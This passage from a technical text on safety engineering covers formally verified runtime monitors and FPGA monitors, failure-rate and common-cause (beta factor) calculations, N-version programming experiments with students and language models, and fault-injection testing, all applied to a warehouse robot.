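Larger monitors need an automatic method. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a series of tools that turns a proved physical model into machine code. It represents every number as a pair of 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. Calculations round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, and a bound that overflows becomes infinite.

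The comparison *a* < *b* is true only if the upper bound of *a* is below the lower bound of *b*. It is false if the lower bound of *a* is at or above the upper bound of *b*. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and the program uses the fallback controller, as it does after a definite rejection.

This method is safe but sometimes too strict, because the bounds do not record how two quantities are related. If *x* is between 1 and 2 and *y* is between 0 and 1, then *x* ≤ *x* + *y* is always true. But the bounds are 1 to 2 on the left and 1 to 3 on the right. They overlap, so the result is "unknown". (Bohrer and colleagues give this example as definitely true, which contradicts their own rule.)

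KeYmaera X proves the physical model safe, and a second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, proves the interval arithmetic sound. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, then generates code for ARM or x64 processors. Because an error in KeYmaera X could undermine every later step, the researchers also wrote a verified program that rechecks its proofs, which took 6.5 seconds for their example. The checker's soundness proof added about 7,000 lines to an existing 15,000.

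They tested the result on a small robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. Its control cycle lasts up to 220 milliseconds, in which it can travel 5.5 centimetres, so the monitor lets it keep driving only if the obstacle is at least that far away. In one test, a deliberately faulty controller accelerated to full speed near an obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

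The model assumes that stopping is instantaneous, and the researchers subtracted a margin of about 2.5 centimetres from the measured distance to justify this. The warehouse robot needs a metre to brake, so its model must include deceleration. Bohrer and colleagues also generated monitors for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration. According to WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work covers ground robots that follow waypoints.

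VeriPhy still requires trust in a good deal of code and several assumptions. The trusted code includes the cores of the two general-purpose theorem provers (about 12,000 lines), a hand-written parser and an arithmetic solver. The drivers for the sensors and motors are unverified, and the proof assumes that they return true readings and carry out commands. It also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot write to the monitor's memory. The generated program may run out of memory and exit, but this would be safe on the robot because its gate applies the brakes when approvals stop.

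### Checking each compilation

A compiler proved correct for every program, like CakeML, takes years to develop. Translation validation takes less work. An ordinary compiler translates the program, and a separate tool then proves that this one output matches its input.

In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) applied this to Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. A Copilot program describes streams of values, such as the average of the last five temperature readings, and conditions that trigger an action. The compiler turns it into C code, which stores the five readings in a small array and overwrites the oldest at each step.

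Their tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the array and the stream hold corresponding values at the start, and that each step preserves this correspondence. Both versions therefore trigger the same actions with the same values at every step. The tool also checks for operations that C leaves undefined. For example, if the program adds 42 to a 32-bit number, the tool must show that the sum cannot exceed the largest 32-bit value.

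The team completed the project in just under a year. Its tests uncovered several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and incorrect C code. In one case, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, although Copilot defines it as 0. If a monitor used the sign to determine whether an object is approaching, this bug could cause a wrong decision when the object is stationary.

CopilotVerifier starts from the written specification, so it does not check the physics behind it. It examines the code in an intermediate form called LLVM, so the proof does not cover the final translation to machine code. Floating-point calculations also need special treatment, which is another reason to use whole numbers in the robot's monitor.

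### Monitors in an FPGA

If the monitor is a circuit, equivalence checking takes the place of compiler verification. A tool proves that the network of gates produced by the synthesis software gives the same outputs as the designer's description of the circuit for every input and stored state. The tool does not check whether that description is correct.

Stamenkovich (2019), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Systems without Verifying Software*, added such monitors to a commercial drone without physically modifying it. The monitors use hardware already present on many high-end drones (Virginia Tech, *Playing by the rules*). Stamenkovich wrote each rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A semi-automatic process then turned each rule into its own small circuit in an FPGA. The circuits work in parallel, and if the drone breaks a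 rule, they override its controller and maintain the correction.

American regulations cap the altitude of such drones at 400 feet, so one rule could be "always, altitude ≤ 400 feet". A circuit that implements this rule perfectly still reacts too late, because the override starts only after the violation. If the drone is climbing at 5 m/s and can slow down at 5 m/s², it rises another 2.5 metres, or about 8 feet. The rule therefore has to account for this extra climb, either with a lower limit or with a formula that includes the climb rate. Stamenkovich also allows the monitors to share sensors with the flight software, and acknowledges that they depend on reliable sensor data and a complete set of rules.

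A follow-up project, *Trusted Unmanned Aerial System Operations*, first confined a commercial drone to a virtual cage and then monitored a simulated flight beyond the operator's sight. Different monitors are active in different phases of the flight. The operator can set the monitors over a wireless link without reprogramming the FPGA, but anyone else who can use the link can also change the limits, so the link belongs to the trusted base.

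Other projects make the circuits easier to review. *Tracing Correctness* presents a translator that turns specifications in the monitoring language RTLola into hardware descriptions, and an assessor can trace each part of a description back to its specification. In *Automatic Co-Synthesis of Hardware and Software Safety Monitors for Embedded Systems*, Rezvani keeps the monitor's inputs and responses in separate modules so that the decision logic between them is simple enough for formal analysis.

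### Rules with time limits

Some rules need a time limit because brief deviations are harmless. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes using the R2U2 monitor to supervise a neural network that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. One rule raises an alarm if the heading is off by more than 10 degrees and does not return to within 8 degrees in about 10 seconds. A switch can then replace the network with a simpler method or stop the aircraft.

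At a taxiing speed of 5 m/s, an aircraft that is 10 degrees off course moves almost 9 metres sideways in 10 seconds. The rule therefore needs a limit on sideways error as well to keep an aircraft on a narrow taxiway. He and colleagues choose that limit by statistically analysing simulated runs. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, and about half did with 40 feet. A proof that R2U2 evaluates its rules correctly would not show whether 40 feet is the right limit.

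R2U2 typically updates its results once or ten times a second. One update a second would be far too slow for the warehouse robot.

### Finishing in time

A verdict must arrive on time as well as be correct. Worst-case timing analysis finds the longest possible path through the program and adds up the slowest possible time for each instruction on that path. It needs a limit on every loop and an accurate model of the processor, including any delays that other cores or devices can cause.

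The robot's monitor has one loop, which finds the smallest distance in a sweep. With 1,000 readings per sweep and at most 20 clock cycles for each, the loop takes at most 0.2 milliseconds on a 100 MHz microcontroller. The stopping test adds about a microsecond. The reaction budget allows 20 milliseconds, so even a pessimistic timing estimate would fit easily. The program must reject any sweep with more readings than expected, because otherwise the number of loop iterations would have no limit.

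For an FPGA, the synthesis software calculates the delay of the slowest signal path between two storage elements and compares it with the clock period. If the delay is short enough, the number of clock cycles determines the response time.

The verified tools help with timing to different degrees. Copilot's C code contains no loops or recursion, which makes timing analysis straightforward. VeriPhy has no timing proof. Its plant monitor checks after each cycle whether the cycle exceeded the time limit, and the program clears unused memory every time to keep the duration predictable. The monitor detects a late cycle only after the robot has driven on for too long, so the limit needs a safety margin.

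### Showing that every command passes through the gate

The proofs so far each concern a single component. Architecture contracts connect the components by listing what each one assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A tool then checks that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions and together imply the system's requirement.

In the robot, the scanner guarantees a complete sweep within 200 milliseconds of a person coming into range. The monitor assumes this and guarantees that it approves only commands that pass the stopping test. The gate guarantees that the motors receive only approved commands. If someone later chooses a scanner that needs 250 milliseconds, the check fails even though no component is defective.

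*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents an aircraft taxiing system from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that uses such contracts. A tool called AGREE checks them. A neural network estimates the position of the centre line from camera images, and three monitors estimate it independently using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. A selector chooses the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager decides whether the aircraft may taxi normally, must slow down or must halt. Collins generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, together with a proof that they are correct.

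To provoke errors, Cofer's team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened to maintain safety. The option to slow down reduces needless stops, because a slower aircraft needs less distance to halt and the estimates have more time to improve. Cofer also asks whether monitors and backup controllers can be simpler to verify than the network. Among his three monitors, this is least obvious for the one that processes images.

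Each component must still be shown to meet its contract. For a small component such as the gate, a model checker can check this by exploring every state the gate can reach. If the gate stores only the age of the last approval (one of 26 values), the positions of two relays and the state of one latch, it has at most 208 states. When a property fails, the model checker returns the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. It could show, for instance, that the planner changes a speed request in shared memory after the monitor has approved it. The checker can find this only if the model includes the shared memory. Similarly, the proof doesn't cover a debug connector that the model omits.

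### A k-induction proof with a narrow result

Systems with infinitely many states need a different technique. In *k*-induction, a tool first shows that a property holds in the first *k* states of every run. It then shows that whenever the property has held for *k* states in a row, it also holds in the next one. Ordinary induction is the case *k* = 1, and a larger *k* helps when a single state contains too little information.

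In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević used this for a self-driving car in which a commander plans paths and a monitor checks them. The monitor calculates the free space around the car and rejects any path that leaves it. Because the monitor's model of the road is less precise than the commander's, it may reject a safe path. The monitor therefore sends its free space to the commander, which plans only within the area that both have identified as free.

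An expert built the model and the proof in less than a month, and a laptop checks the properties in seconds. An early proof attempt failed and produced a counterexample the team had not listed. In it, a faulty commander plans a path that differs from the ideal one but stays within the free space, and the checker correctly lets it through.

Mehmed and colleagues conclude that false alarms are impossible as long as the commander and the monitor both work, but this follows almost immediately from their model's assumptions that a working commander produces the ideal path and that this path passes a working monitor's check. On a real road, two cautious estimates of the free space might overlap so little that the only path both allow is to stop. The proof also assumes that only one part fails at a time and that the final checker fails silently, and it doesn't cover missed hazards, which are the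 errors that injure people.

### seL4 and the cost of proving isolation

VeriPhy assumes that the planner cannot reach the monitor's memory. If both run on one chip, that assumption needs its own proof. The best-known candidate for providing this isolation is the seL4 microkernel. Its proof shows that the C code does only what a mathematical specification permits, and further proofs show that a program cannot change memory it has no right to access. The proofs assume that the processor works correctly and that the system restricts devices with direct memory access. They don't limit how long an operation takes, so timing needs separate analysis.

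Chow and colleagues quote figures for seL4 of 20 lines of proof per line of code and about 350 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, their 82-line monitor for lidar certificates would take one person about three months. They also quote a cost of over $1,000 per line for NASA's flight software, which had no such proof, compared with $10 to $50 for conventional software.

The seL4 proof already exists, so a designer can reuse it. The warehouse robot does not need the proof if its monitor runs on a separate microcontroller.

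### When the world differs from the model

A robot can hit someone even when all five statements are true of it. If the real system does not fit the model, Mitsch and Platzer write, "all bets are off". Suppose a wet floor reduces the robot's deceleration from 2.0 to 1.5 m/s². Braking from full speed then takes 1.33 seconds instead of 1.0, and the robot can hit a person who walks towards it at about 0.7 m/s, although the monitor, the gate and the code have all worked as proved.

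A plant monitor can detect such a difference, but often too late. For example, the robot can measure how well its wheels grip only when it brakes. Bohrer and colleagues therefore guarantee safety after a bad command, but promise only a best effort when the physical assumptions are violated. In their tests, an obstacle moving towards the robot violated those assumptions, because their model contains only stationary obstacles. The model for the warehouse robot includes the walking person, so the proof covers the same event.

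The designer therefore gains more from a cautious model than from a longer proof. Assuming a lower deceleration reduces speed somewhat, but it extends the proof to cover a wet floor.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, extends this scheme to AI systems in general. It calls for a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The paper argues that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, especially in untested situations. AI systems could also do most of the laborious work of finding proofs, because a small trusted program can check a proof whatever its source. The paper accepts an upper limit on the probability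 of harm as a guarantee.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, that such proofs would not give strong guarantees about the physical world. In his view, the available models and measurements are far too incomplete for threats that involve biology or human behaviour, and AI is unlikely to fix this soon enough. The warehouse robot's world model consists of a deceleration, a walking speed and a few delays, all of which an engineer can measure, but a model for a general-purpose assistant would have to predict what people do with the assistant's answers. Nobody knows how to write one that deserves comparable trust.

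Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency later set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under Dalrymple, to develop the necessary tools. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues addressed uncertainty about the world model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their method weighs many possible models by how well each fits the data, and rejects an action if a plausible but pessimistic model predicts too high a risk. They derived bounds on the probability of harm under the true model, provided that it is among the candidates, but left open how to calculate these bounds for a practical system.

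## Calculating the failure rate and checking independence

### One enforcement channel

A proof that the monitor enforces the constraint holds only while the hardware works. The rate of hardware failures that the self-tests miss therefore determines how often the robot loses its protection without anyone noticing.

Under the assumed figures, the robot's monitor and gate have 56 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours. The scanner, brakes and wiring must also work, so their failure rates are added to this. If they contribute 444, the whole enforcement channel has 500 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

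Let λ be this rate, and let τ be the time between full tests that reveal every hidden failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, divide the probability that the channel fails between two tests by the length of the interval:

$$\text{PFH}_1 = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda\tau}}{\tau} \approx \lambda$$

The standards abbreviate the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour as PFH. With a test every 8,760 hours (one year), the robot's channel has a 0.44% chance of failing between tests and a PFH of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the range of SIL 2 and PL d. In a fleet of a thousand robots that each run 5,000 hours a year, two or three would lose enforcement of their safety constraints annually.

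The test interval cancels out of this result. Monthly tests would shorten the time a robot drives without protection, but the channel would fail just as often.

The formula omits detected failures because the robot stops when it detects one. If the robot only reported the fault and kept driving until a technician arrived, those failures would count too. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of a safety function that has to act once a week and takes 24 hours to repair, so there is about a 14% chance that it has to act before the repair is finished.

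### Two channels and the beta factor

Suppose the designer adds a second channel with its own scanner, monitor, gate and brake, and either channel can stop the robot alone. The robot then loses its protection only if both channels fail between the same two tests. If they fail independently, the probability of this is (λτ)², and dividing by τ gives

$$\text{PFH}_2 \approx \lambda^2\tau = (5\times10^{-7})^2 \times 8760 \approx 2.2\times10^{-9}$$

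This is about 230 times better than one channel, but it assumes that no single event ever disables both. The usual correction is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Beta (β) is the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause and therefore strike the other channel as well. The remaining share, 1 − β, is independent:

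$$\text{PFH}_2 \approx (1-\beta)^2\lambda^2\tau + \beta\lambda$$

With a beta of 5%, the first term is 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ and the second is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and common causes account for 93% of it.

Monthly tests would lower the total only to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, because they affect just the first term. A third channel would not help much either, since the model assumes that a common cause disables every channel. Reducing beta to 2% would lower the total to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Once a robot has two channels, making them less alike therefore reduces the failure rate most.

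ISO/DTR 13849-3, a draft ISO technical report for machinery, derives similar formulas and also covers designs in which the two channels differ.

### Where the value of beta comes from

Designers rarely have enough data to measure beta for a new product, so IEC 61508 provides a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity, training and temperature control. The score puts beta between 0.5% and 5% for logic, such as the monitor, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements, such as the brakes.

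Rausand and Lundteigen report several criticisms of this checklist. Even designers find many of its questions hard to answer, the standard does not explain the scores, and improving the design on one or two points does not change the resulting beta.

Field data suggest higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who operated the installations. The researchers suggest betas of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier industry handbook. For pressure, temperature and similar sensors, the value rose from 6% to 15%. The 12.5% common-cause share that Drago and colleagues assumed for complex parts lies within the 11% to 20% range.

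| Beta | Dangerous failures per hour, two channels | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| 1% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| 5% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 15% | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 20% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

Offshore equipment is exposed to weather and corrosion that a warehouse robot is not, so the robot's beta may well be lower. But for certain equipment, some of the installations had no common-cause failures while others had very many. Beta therefore depends on how people install and maintain the equipment as well as on its design, so a manufacturer cannot fix its value at the factory.

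### How much credit the planner earns

All these rates assume that the planner is always wrong, so that the robot causes harm as soon as enforcement fails. But harm also requires the planner to issue an unsafe command. A designer might therefore want to include the probability of an unsafe command in the calculation instead of adding a second channel.

Suppose the robot has one channel and the planner issues unsafe commands at random moments, at an average rate *r*. An accident happens if the channel fails and an unsafe command arrives before the next test. The accident rate is

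$$h = \lambda\left[1-\frac{1-e^{-r\tau}}{r\tau}\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the unsafe command arrives first, averaged over all the moments at which the channel could have failed.

| One unsafe command every | Probability that it comes before the test | Accidents per hour | Hours without an unsafe command needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 99% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 |
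| 10,000 hours | 33% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 30,000 |
| 100,000 hours | 4.3% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 0.44% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3,000,000 |

If the planner errs once every 100 hours, an accident reveals the failed channel within days. The accident rate is then almost equal to the channel's own failure rate, so the planner's reliability does little to reduce it.

If the learned component issues one unsafe command in a million hours, a yearly test almost always finds a failed channel before the next such command. For a function needed this rarely, standards instead calculate the probability that it is unavailable when needed. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces the standard's one-channel formula, which multiplies the dangerous failure rate by the average time the channel stays down. For the robot, that time is half a year, or 4,380 hours, so the probability is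 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,380, or 0.0022. Multiplying this by one unsafe command per million hours gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour again.

This is as good as two perfectly independent channels, but the designer has to demonstrate the planner's error rate. By the 3/*F* rule, that takes three million hours without an unsafe command, or 3.4 years for a hundred robots running continuously, and the count restarts whenever the planner is retrained.

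While the monitor works, it can collect this evidence safely by recording every command it rejects. Its count will be too high because it also brakes for racks as if they were walking people. Someone would have to examine each rejection before excluding it from the count.

The low figure also requires that the planner and the enforcement channel fail independently. If 1% of the channel's hidden failures came from events, such as voltage dips, that also made the planner issue an unsafe command, these events alone would cause 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, more than twice the calculated total. Assuming the planner is always wrong avoids both problems, so it is the better basis for the robot's safety claim.

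### Decomposition under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 has a rule for dividing a safety requirement between two parts of a car. Under this rule, called decomposition, each part must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Developers may then build at least one of them to a lower level:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
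| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

QM stands for quality management and means ordinary good development practice without any safety requirement.

The D + QM split suits a neural planner. The checker must meet the entire ASIL D requirement, so developers don't have to show that a neural network meets a safety standard. With B + B, they would have to build the planner to ASIL B.

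*On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stoffel, 2025) uses decomposition because the chips that run a self-driving car's neural networks are not rated highly enough for random hardware faults. The system runs the driving software on two computers with such chips and compares hashes, which are short codes computed from the results. If the hashes differ, a third computer repeats the calculation to identify the faulty one. In tests that included a heavy truck, handling a fault took up to 3.2 seconds, long enough for a truck at 25 m/s to travel 80 metres.

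Like lockstep, this comparison detects a broken chip but not an error that both copies of the network make.

Decomposition allows less rigorous development, but it does not relax the limit for random hardware failures. Suppose a designer splits an ASIL D requirement into B + B, and each channel has 10⁻⁷ hidden failures per hour, the limit for ASIL B. Together, the channels must still stay below the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. With yearly tests, the beta formula gives a rate below that limit only if beta is below about 10%, and every value Hauge and colleagues suggest is higher.

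The independence requirement also differs between the splits. With B + B, the safety claim depends on the two channels not failing together. With D + QM, the claim doesn't depend on the planner working, and the checker's failure rate already includes power faults and other common causes, so the analysis mainly has to show that the planner cannot make the checker fail.

### Analysing dependent failures

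A dependent-failure analysis identifies one by one the common causes that the beta factor summarises in a single number. Rausand and Lundteigen divide each cause into a root cause, which damages a part, and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to the same damage. If dust blinds both of the robot's scanners, the dust is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that both scanners have the same optics and are mounted at the same height. The designer can keep the hall cleaner, which would help even if there were only one scanner, or choose a second scanner that works differently.

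A reviewer can start by listing everything the two channels have in common:

| Shared item | How it can disable both channels | What the reviewer should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A regulator's voltage rises too high and destroys both monitors | Separate regulators, each with its own cut-off |
| Clock | A slow oscillator lengthens every time limit | Separate oscillators that check each other |
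| Sensor | One fogged window hides a person from both monitors | Two sensors, preferably of different types |
| Supplier | Both relays come from a batch whose contacts weld | Different manufacturers, including for the parts inside |
| Compiler | A bug puts the same wrong instruction into both programs | Different compilers, or a check of the machine code |
| Specification | Both teams use the same wrong braking deceleration | Separately derived limits and brake tests on the finished robot |
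| Training data | Two networks were trained without pictures of crouching people | A monitor without a network, or a measured joint error rate |
| Maintenance | A technician misaligns both scanners on the same day | Different technicians and test dates |

Some common causes, like a voltage surge, act immediately, and others, like vibration, take months. Testing the two channels six months apart helps against the slow ones. A technician who finds that vibration has loosened one scanner can inspect the other before it fails.

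If data exist for a particular cause, the designer can add it to the calculation separately, so that beta covers only the causes without data. Suppose both channels share a regulator that disables them together 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Including this rate more than doubles the total, from 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Giving each channel its own regulator removes this contribution.

No value of beta can account for a mistake in the specification, such as the wrong braking deceleration, because such a mistake makes every robot unsafe from the first day. Having two teams write the monitors might still protect against the teams' own mistakes, if they make different ones.

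### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separate programmers make different mistakes. Working alone from the same specification, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

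Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in pure mathematics, but rounding makes it wrong in borderline cases. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student accounted for an angle of 0° but forgot that it can also be 180°. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. About half the faults they found involved two or more programs.

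Their data can also be compared with beta. When one program failed on an input, another program chosen at random also failed on it in 1.8% of cases, compared with about 0.05% if failures had been independent. A beta of 1.8% would be good for hardware, but this average hides large differences between pairs. Version 20, from California, failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8, from Virginia, failed, so as a backup for version 8 it would have given no protection against that program's failures. A manufacturer that orders two programs cannot tell in advance how far its pair will differ from the average.

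### The replies to the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

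Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voter compares outputs, not faults. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA group had not published a test of whether failures coincided. The group's specification had also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less freedom to differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, whose researchers included Kelly, tested the hypothesis that failures were independent and rejected it.

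Nobody has shown that a better development process makes failures independent. The critics were right that one experiment with small student programs could not settle whether separately written programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson had said so themselves.

Using several versions still greatly reduced failures in the experiment. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and a group of three with a majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on only about one. Designers can therefore use a second program as an extra precaution, but they should not multiply the two failure rates. A robot that brakes when its two monitors disagree uses the second program in this way. Swedish State Railways did something similar near Gothenburg, where two programs controlled the signals and a disagreement turned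 them red.

### Correlated errors between neural networks

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, so researchers have repeated the test with models in place of human programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to 23 models from several companies. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

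On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas independence predicts 115. The Shape of Code also counted the coincident failures within each language and found 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. Almost all of the 429 inputs therefore made at least two programs fail in every language, so changing the language provided almost no protection.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But the improvement was only threefold, compared with about eighteenfold for the students' programs. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought the specification did not cause the common faults. If Ron and colleagues are right, even a specification that experts have carefully revised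 can mislead both students and language models.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 smaller problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that percentage was below 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the wording of the request.

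These networks wrote programs rather than controlling machines. The results are a reason to doubt that two perception networks in a robot would err independently, but they do not show how strongly their errors would be correlated. The designer has to measure that correlation for the specific networks used.

Suppose each of two networks misses one crouching person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If the second network misses 30% of the people the first one misses, both fail about once in 3,300 cases. To rule out such dependence, the designer can test the second network on pictures where the first one missed the person. Showing that the second network misses no more than one in 1,000 of these takes about 3,000 of them without a miss, and collecting that many would take about three million pictures of crouching people.

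## Testing the finished controller and keeping it valid after changes

The failure rates calculated so far depend on figures that the designer assumes before the hardware exists, such as the share of dangerous failures that the robot's self-tests should detect (93%). Engineers check these figures by fault injection, deliberately causing faults in the controller and recording what happens.

### A test plan for the robot

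The robot can be tested in an empty hall, where a motorised sled carries a padded dummy towards it at 1.6 m/s. A recorder with its own clock measures the wheel speed, brake current and distance to the dummy. The robot's log is not enough because it comes from the hardware under test.

The test team starts outside the enforcement channel and works inwards:

| Step | Faults to inject | Required result |
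|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner's output | Constant 2.0 m/s, random speeds, no output, messages of the wrong length, a request that rises after the monitor has approved it | Full braking within 340 ms of the dummy crossing the 3.82 m limit, and standstill before contact |
| 2. Shared resources | A flood of messages, a voltage dip, an overheated accelerator, an attempt by the accelerator to write to the monitor's memory | As in step 1, or earlier braking |
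| 3. Monitor | Flipped bits in the memory and cores, a frozen program, a clock at half speed, corrupted or missing scanner sweeps | Detection within 49 ms, followed by braking or a logged correction |
| 4. Gate | Bridged relay contacts, a transistor that stays on | The second relay stops the robot, which then refuses to restart |

The later steps disable parts of the protection, so their results mean little if the robot fails step 1 with all its hardware intact.

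For each injection, the team records whether a self-test detected the fault, how long the robot took to react, and what state it ended up in. The reaction time varies even without a fault. The scanner's beam passes each point every 100 milliseconds, so the dummy may cross the limit just before the beam arrives or just after it has passed. If the dummy crosses at a random moment, only one run in twenty comes within 5 milliseconds of the longest delay, and the team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of observing at least one such run. The team can save time by synchronising the sled with the scanner so that the dummy always crosses just after the beam has passed.

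The team also needs to know why a test passed. Suppose it flips the bit that changes the robot's minimum distance from 3.82 to 1.77 metres, and the robot still stops before it reaches the dummy. The error-correcting memory may have repaired the bit, in which case its error counter will have gone up by one. But the injection may have hit an unused copy of the table, or the planner may have slowed the robot for another reason. The dummy may also have been standing still, in which case 1.77 metres was enough, because the robot needs only 1.68 metres to stop for a stationary object. If the records don't show why the robot stopped, the team should count the test as failed until someone finds out.

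### Judging a fault by its final effect

The final state matters because many faults that change a circuit's output do no harm. *SafeGen* (Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) simulated an electric motor's control circuit and injected faults that hold a signal permanently at 0 or 1. Of 183,346 such faults, 39,240 changed the circuit's outputs, but when a model of the motor was added to the simulation, only 4,889 changed the motor's torque by more than 10%. Checking only the outputs would have classified about eight times as many faults as dangerous.

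The limit of 10% suited that motor, but it would be too high for the warehouse robot. If the robot used its motor to brake and a fault reduced the torque by 8%, the deceleration would fall to 1.84 m/s². The robot would then need 4.05 metres to stop instead of 3.82 and could touch the person at about 0.2 m/s. The limit for calling a fault "harmless" therefore has to come from the safety constraint.

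A team can use SafeGen to estimate which faults are dangerous before choosing the motor. A language model reads the design documents and writes properties that the circuit must satisfy, and a formal verification tool determines which faults violate them. SafeGen found 81% of the permanent faults that disturbed the torque in the simulation. That figure may be too high, because Tan and colleagues wrote the safety document using the results of an earlier fault simulation of the same design. The tool can help a team decide where to test first, but a test plan based on it alone would miss about a fifth of the dangerous faults.

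### Simulated, electrical and radiation faults

In simulation, the team can flip any bit at any clock cycle and repeat the test exactly. But the results depend on the model, and a model of the logic does not include physical faults such as an overheating regulator or interference on a cable.

In electrical injection, the team cuts wires, connects signals to ground, lowers the supply voltage for a few microseconds, or replaces the monitor's oscillator with an adjustable one. These methods test the actual clock, power supply and gate, but mostly reach only what is accessible from outside the chip. The team can use the debug connector to inject faults into memory bits inside the chip.

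A beam of neutrons or protons flips bits at random throughout the chip, including in registers that the debug connector cannot reach. The team can't choose which bits flip, but it can measure a failure rate. If the beam is a billion times as intense as natural radiation in the warehouse, one hour in the beam corresponds to a billion hours of operation. If the monitor sends three wrong verdicts in that hour and no self-test responds, the best estimate is three dangerous undetected failures per billion hours. With so few events, the true rate could be more than twice as high. The estimate also covers only faults caused by radiation, not welded relays or worn connectors.

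### Injecting faults into an AI accelerator

Simulating a whole chip with an AI accelerator takes too long to test large numbers of faults. In *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of a whole chip with a small accelerator took 76 minutes to run one layer of an image-recognition network. Simulating only the accelerator's central component, a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours (a systolic array), reduced the time for the same layer to 6 seconds. The average speed-up across five grid sizes was 569-fold.

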